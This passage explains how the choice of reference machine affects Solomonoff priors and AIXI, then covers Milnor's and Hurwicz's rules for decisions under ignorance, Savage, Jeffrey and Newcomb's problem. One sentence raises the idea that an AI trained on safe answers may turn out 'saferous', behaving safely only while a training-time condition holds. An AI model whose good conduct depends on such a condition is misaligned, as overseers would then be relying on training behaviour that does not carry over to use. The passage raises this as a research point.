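A hundred bits may also be optimistic. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recall that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which would hardly affect the complexity of *War and Peace*. They suggest a rougher estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the days of small computers, when an interpreter for a language like Pascal took up several kilobytes.

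Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin noted that complexity often appears in an exponent, where a difference of even a few hundred bits would be too large. Bauwens and colleagues give the example of testing whether a coin is fair. If the tosses form a string of length $n$ and complexity $C$, the result counts against fairness with an effective p-value of $2^{C-n}$. A string of 1,000 tosses that a 950-bit program can print gives $2^{-50}$, which is strong evidence against fairness. If the program must be 100 bits longer in another language, the same tosses are no evidence against fairness. A string of 1,000 heads would be strong evidence in either language.

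### A machine with "grue" built in

In the $\pi$ example, evidence eventually corrects a bad choice of language, but in Goodman's problem it can't do so before $t$, because both hypotheses fit every emerald examined until then.

Suppose a string records the colours of a million emeralds in the order people examine them, with 1 for green and 0 for blue, and $t$ comes after the thousandth emerald. "All emeralds are green" is a million 1s, and "all emeralds are grue" is a thousand 1s followed by 0s. Say the first takes 20 bits on an ordinary machine and the second takes 50, because its program must also specify when to switch. The odds are then $2^{30}$ (about a billion) to 1 in favour of green.

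A second machine could run each program as the ordinary one does, but swap 1s and 0s after the thousandth place before printing. This machine is also universal, because a program can cancel the swap by making the same swap itself. On this machine, the 20-bit program that used to print the green string prints the grue string, and the 50-bit program prints the green one. The odds are then a billion to one in favour of grue, and observing the first thousand emeralds does not change them.

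The invariance theorem still holds, since about 30 bits of instructions are enough to translate between the machines. If the next emerald is green, a person using the new machine needs about 30 extra bits to encode it and then agrees with everyone else. That is few bits over a million emeralds, but Goodman asked what to expect of the next one.

The switch doesn't have to involve time. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. We learn that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and want to know $f(0)$. The obvious guess is $f(x)=x$, which gives 0, but

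$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits equally well and gives 9. On a machine that adds the product of the three brackets to every function it prints, the second function is as short as the first was on ours. Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the point to AI: training a system on safe answers equally trains it on "saferous" ones, which are safe only while some condition that held throughout training continues to hold.

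### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

Each universal machine gives a version of Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that these versions are exactly the weighted mixtures of all hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with positive weights set by some computable rule. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights, so Solomonoff's prior is less of an objective alternative to a subjective Bayesian's choice of prior than it appears.

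There is a lot of freedom in choosing the universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) includes a lemma showing that if $\xi$ is one of these priors and $\rho$ is any hypothesis in the class, then $0.01\,\xi + 0.99\,\rho$ is also one of these priors. So some universal machine yields a prior that puts 99% of its weight on the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, and another could yield one that puts as much weight on the next grapes being rotten. Solomonoff's approach excludes only priors that rule out some computable hypothesis completely.

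This also weakens the claim that the approach justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. For any prior, we can design a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest descriptions, so any prior favours simplicity by the standards of some language. Sterkenburg adds that we can derive the same class of priors by feeding the machines bits from many sources other than a fair coin. A program's weight then no longer depends only on its length. The approach is guaranteed to learn because it gives every hypothesis some weight.

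Advocates can reply that the effect of the weights disappears as data accumulate. If a computable process generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of all these priors converge to the true probabilities, and so to one another. But for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions don't converge to each other. These sequences are uncomputable, because on any computable sequence the predictions of both priors converge to the truth.

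This is consistent with the bound on the priors, because that bound concerns the probability of the whole sequence so far. If the ratio between two priors kept switching between 1 and 2, it would stay bounded, but at every step one predictor would give the next bit twice the probability the other did.

No program can calculate the predictions exactly, so real methods can only approximate them. Sterkenburg reports a dilemma due to the philosopher Sven Neth. An advocate can answer the complaint that the predictions are incomputable by using approximations, or the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by appealing to convergence, but not both, because two approximations need not converge. Also, for any computable method there is a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, so advice to approximate the ideal doesn't favour one computable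 method over another.

### The search for a natural machine

Several people have proposed a particular machine to settle the choice. Levin described one that he hoped would differ from other natural choices by at most a few hundred bits, and perhaps only tens. Chaitin based one on the programming language LISP. John Tromp used combinatory logic, a very small formal language in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues write that Levin's machine seems never to have been used, and that nobody but Chaitin has made essential use of his.

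A stricter definition doesn't narrow the choice either. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities be the lowest possible, up to a constant. Solomonoff made the stronger requirement that the machine run every other machine's programs when a prefix, fixed for each machine, is added to them. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both conditions allow exactly the same complexity functions, including one that gives every string an even complexity and one that gives every string an odd complexity.

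Müller made the more ambitious proposal of weighting machines by how easily other machines can imitate them. The machine with a million coin tosses built in can imitate the ordinary machine by putting a "1" before the program, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the one with the tosses. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. Suppose any universal machine is fed random bits, so that it imitates one machine after another as it reads them. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, and nobody would have to choose a starting point.

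Müller proves that there are no such shares. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. If those probabilities were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, the walk would have about a 29% chance of following the chain forever. Because the walk has a positive chance of never returning, it can't settle into fixed shares.

Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares, but then we have to choose one. If one collection has stable shares, so does the collection we get by applying the same computable rearrangement to the output of every machine in it. Müller interprets a rearrangement as renaming the things that the strings describe, and argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave this ambiguity. The grue machine is an example of such a renaming, because it differs from the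 ordinary machine only in which string stands for which history of emeralds.

Another idea is to average over all the universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that this gives exactly the class of priors we started with. One half of the proof is easy, because an average of mixtures is a mixture of the same hypotheses with averaged weights. The other half shows that every one of Solomonoff's priors is an average over all the machines with suitable weights.

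For the emeralds, if we give the ordinary machine and the grue machine equal weight, the odds of green against grue are even. If we give the ordinary machine 90% of the weight, the odds are about 9 to 1. The odds of the hypotheses follow the weights we give the machines, much as the answer for the cube factory depended on how many ways of making cubes we counted.

Young wanted to model learning from a collection of separate sequences. The average is useful for this because data shift the weight towards machines that predicted well. Young also sees a partial answer to the question of natural machines, namely that if some universal machines are better suited to induction than others, the better ones can't form a class that allows arbitrary weights over all of them.

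### When the prior guides action

A badly chosen machine adds only a limited amount of error to a predictor's forecasts because each new bit tests them, but an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI holds a Solomonoff-style prior over computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that it has no counterpart of the invariance theorem.

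In one of their examples, the agent cares only about its first $m$ steps, and the machine uses the first $m$ bits of its random program to scramble the agent's actions. With two actions and one step, the machine in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the actions before the environment responds, so both actions have the same expected reward. The same holds for any number of steps up to $m$, so on this machine every way of behaving is optimal.

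Their other example makes the agent dogmatic. It starts with any computable policy, such as "never open the left door". One environment behaves just as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A mixture that gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior weight 0.05 is still a universal prior, by the lemma above. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at 10 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward from deviating is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. As long as the ordinary prior expects a reward of more than 0.1 from following the policy, the agent will never open the door and never find out what is behind it.

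The agent avoids the only evidence that would correct this prior. Leike and Hutter mention remedies that make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. They also show that, with a suitable choice of machine, any computable policy can score close to the top on a standard measure of general intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over environments weighted by the prior.

### Claims that hold on every machine

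Researchers often avoid the question by fixing a universal machine without saying which one, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does. This is harmless if the result holds for every universal machine. McQueen and Müller discuss Müller's theory that algorithmic probability governs what an observer will experience next, which Müller takes to predict only what holds for all such machines. The machine must stay fixed as the data grow, because otherwise someone could always switch to a new one that undoes what had been learned from the data.

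Many interesting claims hold on every machine. For example, if a sequence consists entirely of 1s, the probability that the next bit is 1 approaches 1 as the sequence grows. But how soon this happens depends on the machine. After twenty 1s, some machines make another 1 nearly certain, while a machine that assigned 99% of its prior to "twenty 1s and then 0s" makes a 0 nearly certain.

For a fixed amount of data, the machines together therefore allow probabilities from almost 0 to almost 1, the same range that resulted when Halpern and Koller demanded invariance under every faithful translation. Müller compares the theory to approximations in physics that work when some quantity is small, although nobody defines exactly how small. The comparison is fair, but physicists can usually check such an approximation against experiments, and we have no comparable way to tell when a sequence is long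 enough for the choice of machine not to matter.

### Agreeing on a machine

Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing a machine by convention. They call it a "Schelling point", meaning a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to. The machine should be simple, and the programs used in their proofs should be short on it. They put everything a particular person knows into an oracle, a store of data the machine can consult.

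The relevant measure is then how accessible something is to a particular person. To someone with no library, *Hamlet* is a long string. Someone with a Unix shell and an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. The same is true of programming languages. If the oracle contains interpreters for a thousand languages, a program can select one with an address of about 20 bits and a fixed lookup instruction, whereas writing out the interpreter might take tens of thousands of bits.

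They prove that, apart from a small constant, another predictor can beat this one only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the oracle lacks. They claim only that no method within the person's reach will do much better, not that the predictions will be accurate.

The convention removes most of the arbitrariness in the choice of machine, but some of it reappears in the oracle. If everything in a person's library were written in the language of "grue", they would expect emeralds to be blue after $t$, and the theorem would still hold for them. Ebtekar and colleagues could accept this, because they intend predictions to depend on what each person has learned. Their proposal is then close to Titelbaum's view that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to the person who has the evidence, but it adds a guarantee about long-run losses.

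## Choosing without probabilities when states can be split

Leike and Hutter's agent needs a prior before it can compare its actions, and so far every way of finding a prior has involved some choice of description. We might therefore try to choose without a prior. In the 1940s and early 1950s, statisticians and economists proposed several rules for decisions under ignorance, in which a person knows what each act would lead to in each state but assigns no probabilities to the states.

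### Four rules and one table

A decision table has a row for each act, a column for each state and a payoff in each cell. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a person wants an outcome, on a scale where a sure 5 is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 10 and 0. Suppose that A is a bet on rain and B is a safe alternative:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |

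The equal-weights rule, often named after Laplace, applies the principle of indifference to the states and picks the act with the highest average payoff, which here is A, with an average of 5. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the act whose worst payoff is highest, which here is B.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the best and the worst. We fix a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and an act with best payoff $M$ and worst payoff $m$ scores

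$$\alpha M + (1-\alpha)m .$$

A scores $10\alpha$ and B scores 4, so we should pick A if $\alpha$ is more than 0.4. To find our own $\alpha$, we can ask what sure payoff would be exactly as good as A and divide it by 10.

The minimax regret rule, due to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage, measures regret as the gap between a payoff and the best one available in the same state. A's greatest regret is 4 (if it stays dry) and B's is 6 (if it rains), so the rule picks A.

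Suppose we split "dry" into "dry and cloudy" and "dry and sunny". A yields 0 in both and B yields 4 in both, so the decision problem seems unchanged.

| Rule | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A (5 to 4) | B (4 to 3.33) |
| Maximin | B (4 to 0) | B (4 to 0) |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha = 0.3$ | B (4 to 3) | B (4 to 3) |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha = 0.6$ | A (6 to 4) | A (6 to 4) |
| Minimax regret | A (regret 4 to 6) | A (regret 4 to 6) |

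Only the equal-weights rule changes its answer. If we split "rain" instead, A's average rises to 6.67.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that its choice between two acts can depend on a third act that it doesn't pick. Suppose a third act, C, pays 0 if it rains and 9 if it stays dry. A's regret in the dry state rises to 9, B's greatest regret is still 6, and C's is 10, so the rule now picks B instead of A. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, consider comparing the acts two at a time to avoid this, but the comparisons can then form a cycle. If three acts pay (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) in three states, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

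### Milnor's conditions

Each rule fails some test that seems reasonable. The mathematician John Milnor therefore listed the tests and worked out which combination singles out each rule, first in a 1951 memorandum, *Games Against Nature*, and then in a paper published in 1954. All four rules satisfy three of his conditions: they rank all the acts in a transitive order, they ignore the labels of acts and states, and they rank one act above another if its payoff is higher in every state.

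The table shows how the rules fare on the other seven. "Assumed" marks the conditions that, together with those three, single out the rule.

| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity: a strict preference that holds all along a sequence of tables doesn't reverse in the limit | holds | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Linearity: changing the unit or zero of utility doesn't matter | holds | holds | assumed | holds |
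| Row adjunction: adding an act doesn't reorder the old ones | assumed | assumed | assumed | fails |
| Column linearity: adding a fixed bonus to every payoff in one state doesn't matter | assumed | fails | fails | assumed |
| Column duplication: adding a copy of a state doesn't matter | fails | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Convexity: a coin toss between two equally good acts is no worse than either | holds | assumed | fails | assumed |
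| Special row adjunction: adding an act that never pays more than some old act doesn't reorder the old ones | holds | holds | holds | assumed |

The equal-weights rule follows from conditions that don't involve probability. We can compare A with B by introducing a new act that gives 5 in both states. Column linearity lets us subtract 5 from every payoff in the rain column, so that A gives (5, 0) and the new act gives (0, 5). These differ only in the labels of the states, so they are equally good. But the new act gives more than B in both states, so A is better than B.

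Maximin follows from a similar argument. By symmetry, acts that pay (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) are equally good. A coin toss between them is worth (0, 5, 5), and by convexity this is no worse than either. So lowering the best payoff from 10 to 5 makes an act no worse as long as the worst payoff stays the same. We can then lower 5 to 2.5, and so on, so in the limit an act that always pays 0 is as good as one that might pay 10. Hurwicz's rule fails convexity because, for any positive $\alpha$, (0, 5, 5) scores less than (0, 0, 10).

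No rule can satisfy row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication along with the three shared conditions. Row adjunction and column linearity already lead to equal weights, and equal weights violate column duplication. Someone who likes equal weights could first merge any states across which each available act's payoff stays the same, and then take averages. With "dry" split in two, this would merge the dry states again and pick A. But if we add a hopeless act that pays 0 in the first two states and 1 if it is dry and sunny, we can no longer merge the dry states, and the choice switches to B.

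### Only the best and the worst

Hurwicz was less interested in his own formula than in the whole class of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst payoffs. He published a first characterisation of the class in 1951 and later improved it with Kenneth Arrow. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates their theorem. It assumes that

- the rule ranks the acts in a transitive order, and the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on which others are available;
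- an act that pays at least as much as another in every state ranks at least as high;
- the labels of acts and states don't matter;
- deleting a state that duplicates another, for every available act, doesn't matter.

Any such rule ranks acts by their best and worst payoffs alone. If one act is at least as good as another in both respects, it ranks at least as high.

The proof needs only a few steps, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version for three states. Compare an act that pays (0, 0, 10) with one that pays (10, 10, 0). Neither distinguishes the first state from the second, so we can merge them, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in their labels, so the two original acts are equally good. Relabelling (10, 10, 0) gives (0, 10, 10), so this is as good as (0, 0, 10) too. An act that pays 0, 10 and something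 in between must rank between them:

$$(0, 0, 10) \;\le\; (0, x, 10) \;\le\; (0, 10, 10) = (0, 0, 10).$$

Every value of $x$ from 0 to 10 is therefore equally good. With more states, we can raise all the middle payoffs to the best or lower them to the worst in the same way.

The theorem allows rules other than Hurwicz's formula, such as picking the act with the highest worst payoff and using the best payoff only to break ties. If we also require linearity, continuity and that an act with a higher payoff in every state ranks higher, only Hurwicz's formula remains, for some $\alpha$. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, by Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), derives a similar result from different conditions for a person who can't list any states and knows only each act's possible outcomes.

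### What the theorem costs

Luce and Raiffa give an example with 100 states. One act pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99, and another pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the other 99. Both have a best payoff of 1 and a worst payoff of 0, so every rule that depends only on the best and worst payoffs treats them as equally good. Critics find the first act obviously better.

In a more extreme example, C pays 0 in the first state and 10 in the other 99, while D pays 10 in the last state and 0 in the other 99. C never pays less than D and pays 10 more in 98 of the states, but the theorem still implies that they are equally good.

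Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turns this into an impossibility result. He strengthens the condition about acts that do at least as well as another, so that an act that never does worse and sometimes does better must rank higher. This conflicts with the other three conditions, as the proof above shows, where (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) ranked equally. Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to equal weights, that they depend on how we divide up the states, also rules out every plausible rival.

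Maximin and Hurwicz's rule both violate the stronger condition. To fix this, Luce and Raiffa suggest discarding every act that another act beats in this way before applying the rule. This removes D. But (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) are still tied when they are the only acts, and adding (0, 10, 10) eliminates the first but not the second. The ranking of two acts then depends on which other acts are available, though this seems a less serious problem than being indifferent between C and D.

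Another option is leximin, which breaks ties between worst payoffs by comparing the next worst, and so on. It satisfies the stronger condition, but its choices can change when a state is split. If one act yields (0, 5) and another yields (3, 0), leximin picks the first act, because the worst payoffs are equal and 5 is more than 3. If we split the first state in two, the acts yield (0, 0, 5) and (3, 3, 0), and leximin picks the second act, because its second-worst payoff is 3 rather than 0.

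Maskin used a different form of invariance: adding states in which all acts have the same payoff doesn't change the choice. This condition, together with the ranking conditions, symmetry, the stronger condition on dominance, continuity and linearity, again gives equal weights. If only the order of the outcomes matters, not the distances between them, similar conditions allow only leximin and its optimistic counterpart, which starts from the best payoff.

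Counting outcomes instead of states doesn't help either. If we give each distinct outcome of an act equal weight, the number of states that lead to it no longer matters. But Gustafsson points out that acts with values (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) across three states would then both average 1.5, although the second is never worse and is better in one state.

### How ignorant is complete ignorance?

Hurwicz replies that people who prefer the first act in the 100-state example are not completely ignorant, because they think the true state is more likely to be among the other 99 than to be the first. A completely ignorant person has no grounds for thinking this, since the same 99 states could be described as one. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, likewise avoid presupposing a fixed list of states, and they regard this as the most important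 difference between their approach and theories based on subjective probability.

This defence works for Luce and Raiffa's two acts. If we allow every prior, some favour the first act and others the second, and the expected payoff of each can be anything from 0 to 1. Halpern and Koller's invariant procedures left a similar range for the probability of "colourful". The defence is weaker for C and D, because every prior gives C an expected payoff at least as high as D's, and many give it a higher one. We can see that C is the better choice without any opinion about which states are likely, so ignorance can't be a reason for indifference.

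The more common reply is that complete ignorance rarely occurs, and some defenders of the duplication condition agree. Luce and Raiffa describe a quiz show contestant who has won $32,000 and must decide whether to try for $64,000. Nobody has attempted that question before, but the contestant knows that the public would resent the sponsor if it were impossible, that an easy one would set a bad precedent, and how quickly the earlier questions got harder. This information is too vague to give a probability directly, but a rule that considers only the best and worst outcomes does not take it into account at all.

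The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that there are any real situations in which a person can't assign probabilities. He thinks cases of ignorance are still worth studying because all the rules for choosing in them are terrible, which helps explain why rational people need probabilities. That is a good reason to want probabilities, but it doesn't give a person with no relevant evidence a way to choose them.

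### Merging states before or after

The philosopher Martin Peterson approaches the problem by separating two kinds of rule. Some select an act from a decision table, while others, which he calls transformative decision rules, turn one decision problem into another by changing the acts, states, probabilities or values. His examples in *Transformative Decision Rules* (2003) include the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the states in a table that has none. Merging states that lead to the same outcomes is another transformation.

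The online discussion *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* quotes an example from Peterson's 2009 textbook. A photographer in America hears that Julia Roberts will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York, and knows nothing about which is more likely. The photographer can stay or fly to Paris:

| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fly to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

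With equal probabilities for the three cities, staying has an expected payoff of about $6,667 and flying about $5,667. But each act pays the same in Los Angeles as in New York, so the photographer could first merge the two into "America". With equal probabilities for Paris and America, the expected payoff is $5,000 for staying and $5,500 for flying.

The answer depends on whether the photographer merges states before or after spreading probability equally. If the photographer assigns the probabilities first and then merges the American cities, America gets 2/3 and the answer stays the same. Peterson and Hansson (2005), in *Order-independent transformative decision rules*, use a single axiom to characterise the sets of such rules that we can apply in any order, and this pair is not one of those sets.

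Merging first discards the information that America contains two of the cities, but that information helps only if having two names on the list is evidence about where an actress will go. Keynes rejected the same idea when he considered the two parts of the British Isles. If the photographer has evidence about the actress's plans, the probabilities should come from that evidence and not from the number of columns.

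To justify equal weights, we would need a way to say which states are really distinct. Gustafsson considers treating two states as different if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. He says "possible" and not "available" because otherwise adding an act could change the list of states and so the ranking of the old acts. But almost any detail can affect the outcome of some possible act. Someone could bet on which hotel Roberts will choose, so the photographer would have to split each city by its hotels, and the case for flying to Paris would depend on how many hotels Paris has.

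## Expected utility and the choice of states

If the photographer gives Paris a probability of 1/2, the probabilities of the Paris hotels must add up to 1/2, however many we list. Splitting a state therefore can't change the probability-weighted average of the payoffs. The choice of states can still matter if a state leaves open something the person cares about, or if an act is evidence about which state is true.

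### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage worked out the standard theory of choice with probabilities. In this theory, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, a state describes the world in enough detail for us to work out what each act would lead to. If $A(s)$ is the consequence of act $A$ in state $s$, and $u$ gives its utility, the expected utility of $A$ is

$$U(A) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(A(s)).$$

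The probabilities can be derived from a person's preferences instead of being supplied in advance. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), lists postulates for preferences among acts and proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if they had one particular probability distribution over the states and one utility scale. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe this theorem as the goal of his whole system.

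Savage saw a difficulty in specifying the consequences of a choice. He imagined a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and the thousand dollars that either would cost. Even if Jones is certain to get whichever he chooses, how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on many things he doesn't know yet, such as whether he will get the long holiday he hopes for. A consequence in a "small world", a simplified description of one decision, is therefore an uncertain prospect in the "grand world", which includes everything Jones cares about.

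This can distort the probabilities. Suppose that Ines thinks the government and the opposition are equally likely to win an election. She cares about money only for what it buys, and $100 buys 2 baskets of goods if prices are low and 1 if they are high. She expects prices to depend on who wins:

| State | Ines's credence | Baskets that $100 buys |
|---|---|---|
| government wins, low prices | 0.4 | 2 |
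| government wins, high prices | 0.1 | 1 |
| opposition wins, low prices | 0.1 | 2 |
| opposition wins, high prices | 0.4 | 1 |

A bet that pays $100 if the government wins is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 baskets to her. The same bet on the opposition is worth 0.6, and $60 for certain is worth 0.9. Suppose we describe her choices with only two states, one for each winner, and treat "$100" as a single consequence. She is indifferent between $60 and the bet on the government, so we conclude that she gives the government a probability of 0.6, although her credence is 0.5. All her choices among money bets on the election are consistent with 0.6, because $x$ dollars if the government wins and $y$ if the opposition wins are always worth as much to her as $0.6x + 0.4y$ dollars for certain.

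The mistake in the two-state description was the assumption that $100 is worth the same whoever wins. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later told the economist Robert Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of this kind of problem. If utilities can depend on the state, preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities.

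The four-state description may also be too coarse, since a basket of goods might be worth less to Ines if she falls ill. Joyce (2000) concludes in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for grand-world decisions, in which the act and the state together settle everything the person cares about. But nobody can list the states of the grand world, so people can use the formula only in small worlds, where it might be wrong. Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

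Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, responds by claiming less for the theory. On his view, we construct a small world, and an expected utility calculation within it is an argument that compares our problem to a gambler's in a game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, adds that critics of probabilistic theories face the same difficulty, because their alternatives also use simplified descriptions.

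### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by giving a value to every proposition, including the proposition that the person performs a certain act. The value $V(A)$ measures how welcome it would be to learn that $A$ is true. Write $AS$ for "$A$ and $S$". For any partition into states $S$,

$$V(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A)\,V(AS).$$

To see why the partition makes no difference, let $V(A)$ be the average value of the fully specified possibilities $w$ in which $A$ is true, weighted by their probabilities given $A$. Then

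$$\sum_S P(S \mid A)\,V(AS) = \sum_S \frac{P(AS)}{P(A)} \sum_{w \in AS} \frac{P(w)}{P(AS)}\,V(w)$$

$$= \sum_{w \in A} \frac{P(w)}{P(A)}\,V(w) = V(A).$$

The factor $P(AS)$ cancels, and each $w$ in $A$ belongs to exactly one $S$, so the sum covers the same possibilities however we group them.

Ines can therefore evaluate her bet on the government with any states she likes. With the two winners as states, the bet is worth 1.8 baskets on average if the government wins and 0 otherwise, which gives 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Low and high prices don't determine whether she wins the bet, but with them as states it is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 baskets on average if prices are low and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if they are high, which again gives 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

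Joyce regards this invariance as something that any reasonable theory of choice must have, since all real decisions are small-world decisions. It comes at a price, because preferences determine probabilities less firmly in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Set the value of a certain truth at 0. Ethan Bolker proved that if we pick a suitable number $c$ and replace every credence and value by

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(1 + cV(X)), \qquad V'(X) = V(X)\,\frac{1+c}{1+cV(X)},$$

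all the preferences stay the same. For example, suppose someone gives each party a probability of 1/2 and values the two results at 1 and −1. With $c = 0.2$, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 and the values become 1 and −1.5. No choice could reveal which pair of numbers is right.

Joyce thinks this matters less than it seems. Savage gets unique probabilities only by assuming that, for any two events, some prospects are equally desirable in both, but often no plausible prospects are. Joyce would instead place requirements directly on beliefs. This is reasonable, since Ines knows that her credence is 0.5 even if nobody can infer it from her bets.

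### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of each state conditional on the act. This causes trouble in a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor who is right about 99% of people, whichever choice they make, sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only the closed box, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Should the person take only the closed box, or both?

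We can describe the states by what the closed box contains or by whether the prediction was right:

| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Either pair of states, together with the act, settles the payoff, so both pairs meet Savage's definition. Apply his formula to the first pair, and let $p$ be the probability that the box is full. Taking the closed box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever $p$ is. With the second pair, taking the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth

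$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000 .$$

Even simple reasoning about choice depends here on how the states are described. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that someone who would buy a house if the Democrats won the next election, and also if the Republicans won, should buy it without waiting for the result. By the same reasoning, a person who would take both boxes if the closed one were full, and also if it were empty, should take both. But if the states are instead whether the prediction is right or wrong, the person would take one box if it were right and both if it were wrong, so the principle doesn't apply.

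"Right" is related to "full" much as "match" was related to "heads" in the coin and rain example. Each pair of states is independent of the act in a different sense. Our credence that the prediction was right is 0.99 whatever the person chose, while our credence that the box is full is either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the choice. But the choice can't affect what is in the box, and it does affect whether the prediction turns out to be right.

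Jeffrey's formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, on either partition. For someone who takes both boxes, for instance, the probabilities of "full" and "empty" are 0.01 and 0.99, which again give $11,000. Evidential decision theorists accept this result and take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists think that doing so confuses good news with good effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains how the same split occurs in the prisoner's dilemma. If two isolated prisoners are likely to choose alike, cooperating has a higher expected utility than defecting when calculated with conditional probabilities, but a lower one when calculated with causal probabilities.

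### Lewis's partition

David Lewis proposed a causal theory in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His states are dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things the person cares about depend, or don't depend, on what they do now. If $K$ ranges over these hypotheses,

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(AK).$$

In Newcomb's problem, the dependency hypotheses are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each. "The prediction is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because the person's choice affects whether it is true.

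The hypotheses don't have to settle everything. "The box is full whatever I do" leaves open what $1 million will buy, and $V(AK)$ averages over the possibilities by Jeffrey's formula, so we can divide them up however we like. This is why Joyce thinks a causal theorist still needs Jeffrey's account of value, even though he rejects it as a guide to choice.

However, we can't divide up the dependency hypotheses as we like. If we merge "full" and "empty" into a single state, that state is certain, and Lewis's formula becomes Jeffrey's. Taking one box is then better by $979,000. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes such theories as relying on a "privileged partition".

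Lewis has a better reason for his partition than Keynes had for countries or sovereign states. A person deciding what to do wants to know what their acts will bring about, which is what a dependency hypothesis specifies. His theory also allows many other partitions. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* explains that Lewis called a partition "rich" if, once we know the act and the state, also learning the dependency hypothesis would not change the value. The partition into "full" and "empty" is rich, and would still be rich if we added the weather. We can use any rich partition whose states the person cannot influence.

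We can also make a causal theory fully invariant. Let $P_A(w)$ be the probability of $w$ on the supposition that the person does $A$, keeping fixed whatever $A$ can't affect, and take the average value of all the possibilities with these weights. Grouping them differently can't change the average, for the same reason as before. If $p$ is again the probability that the box is full, the prediction is right with probability $p$ on the supposition that the person takes one box, and $1-p$ on the supposition that they take both. Taking both is then worth

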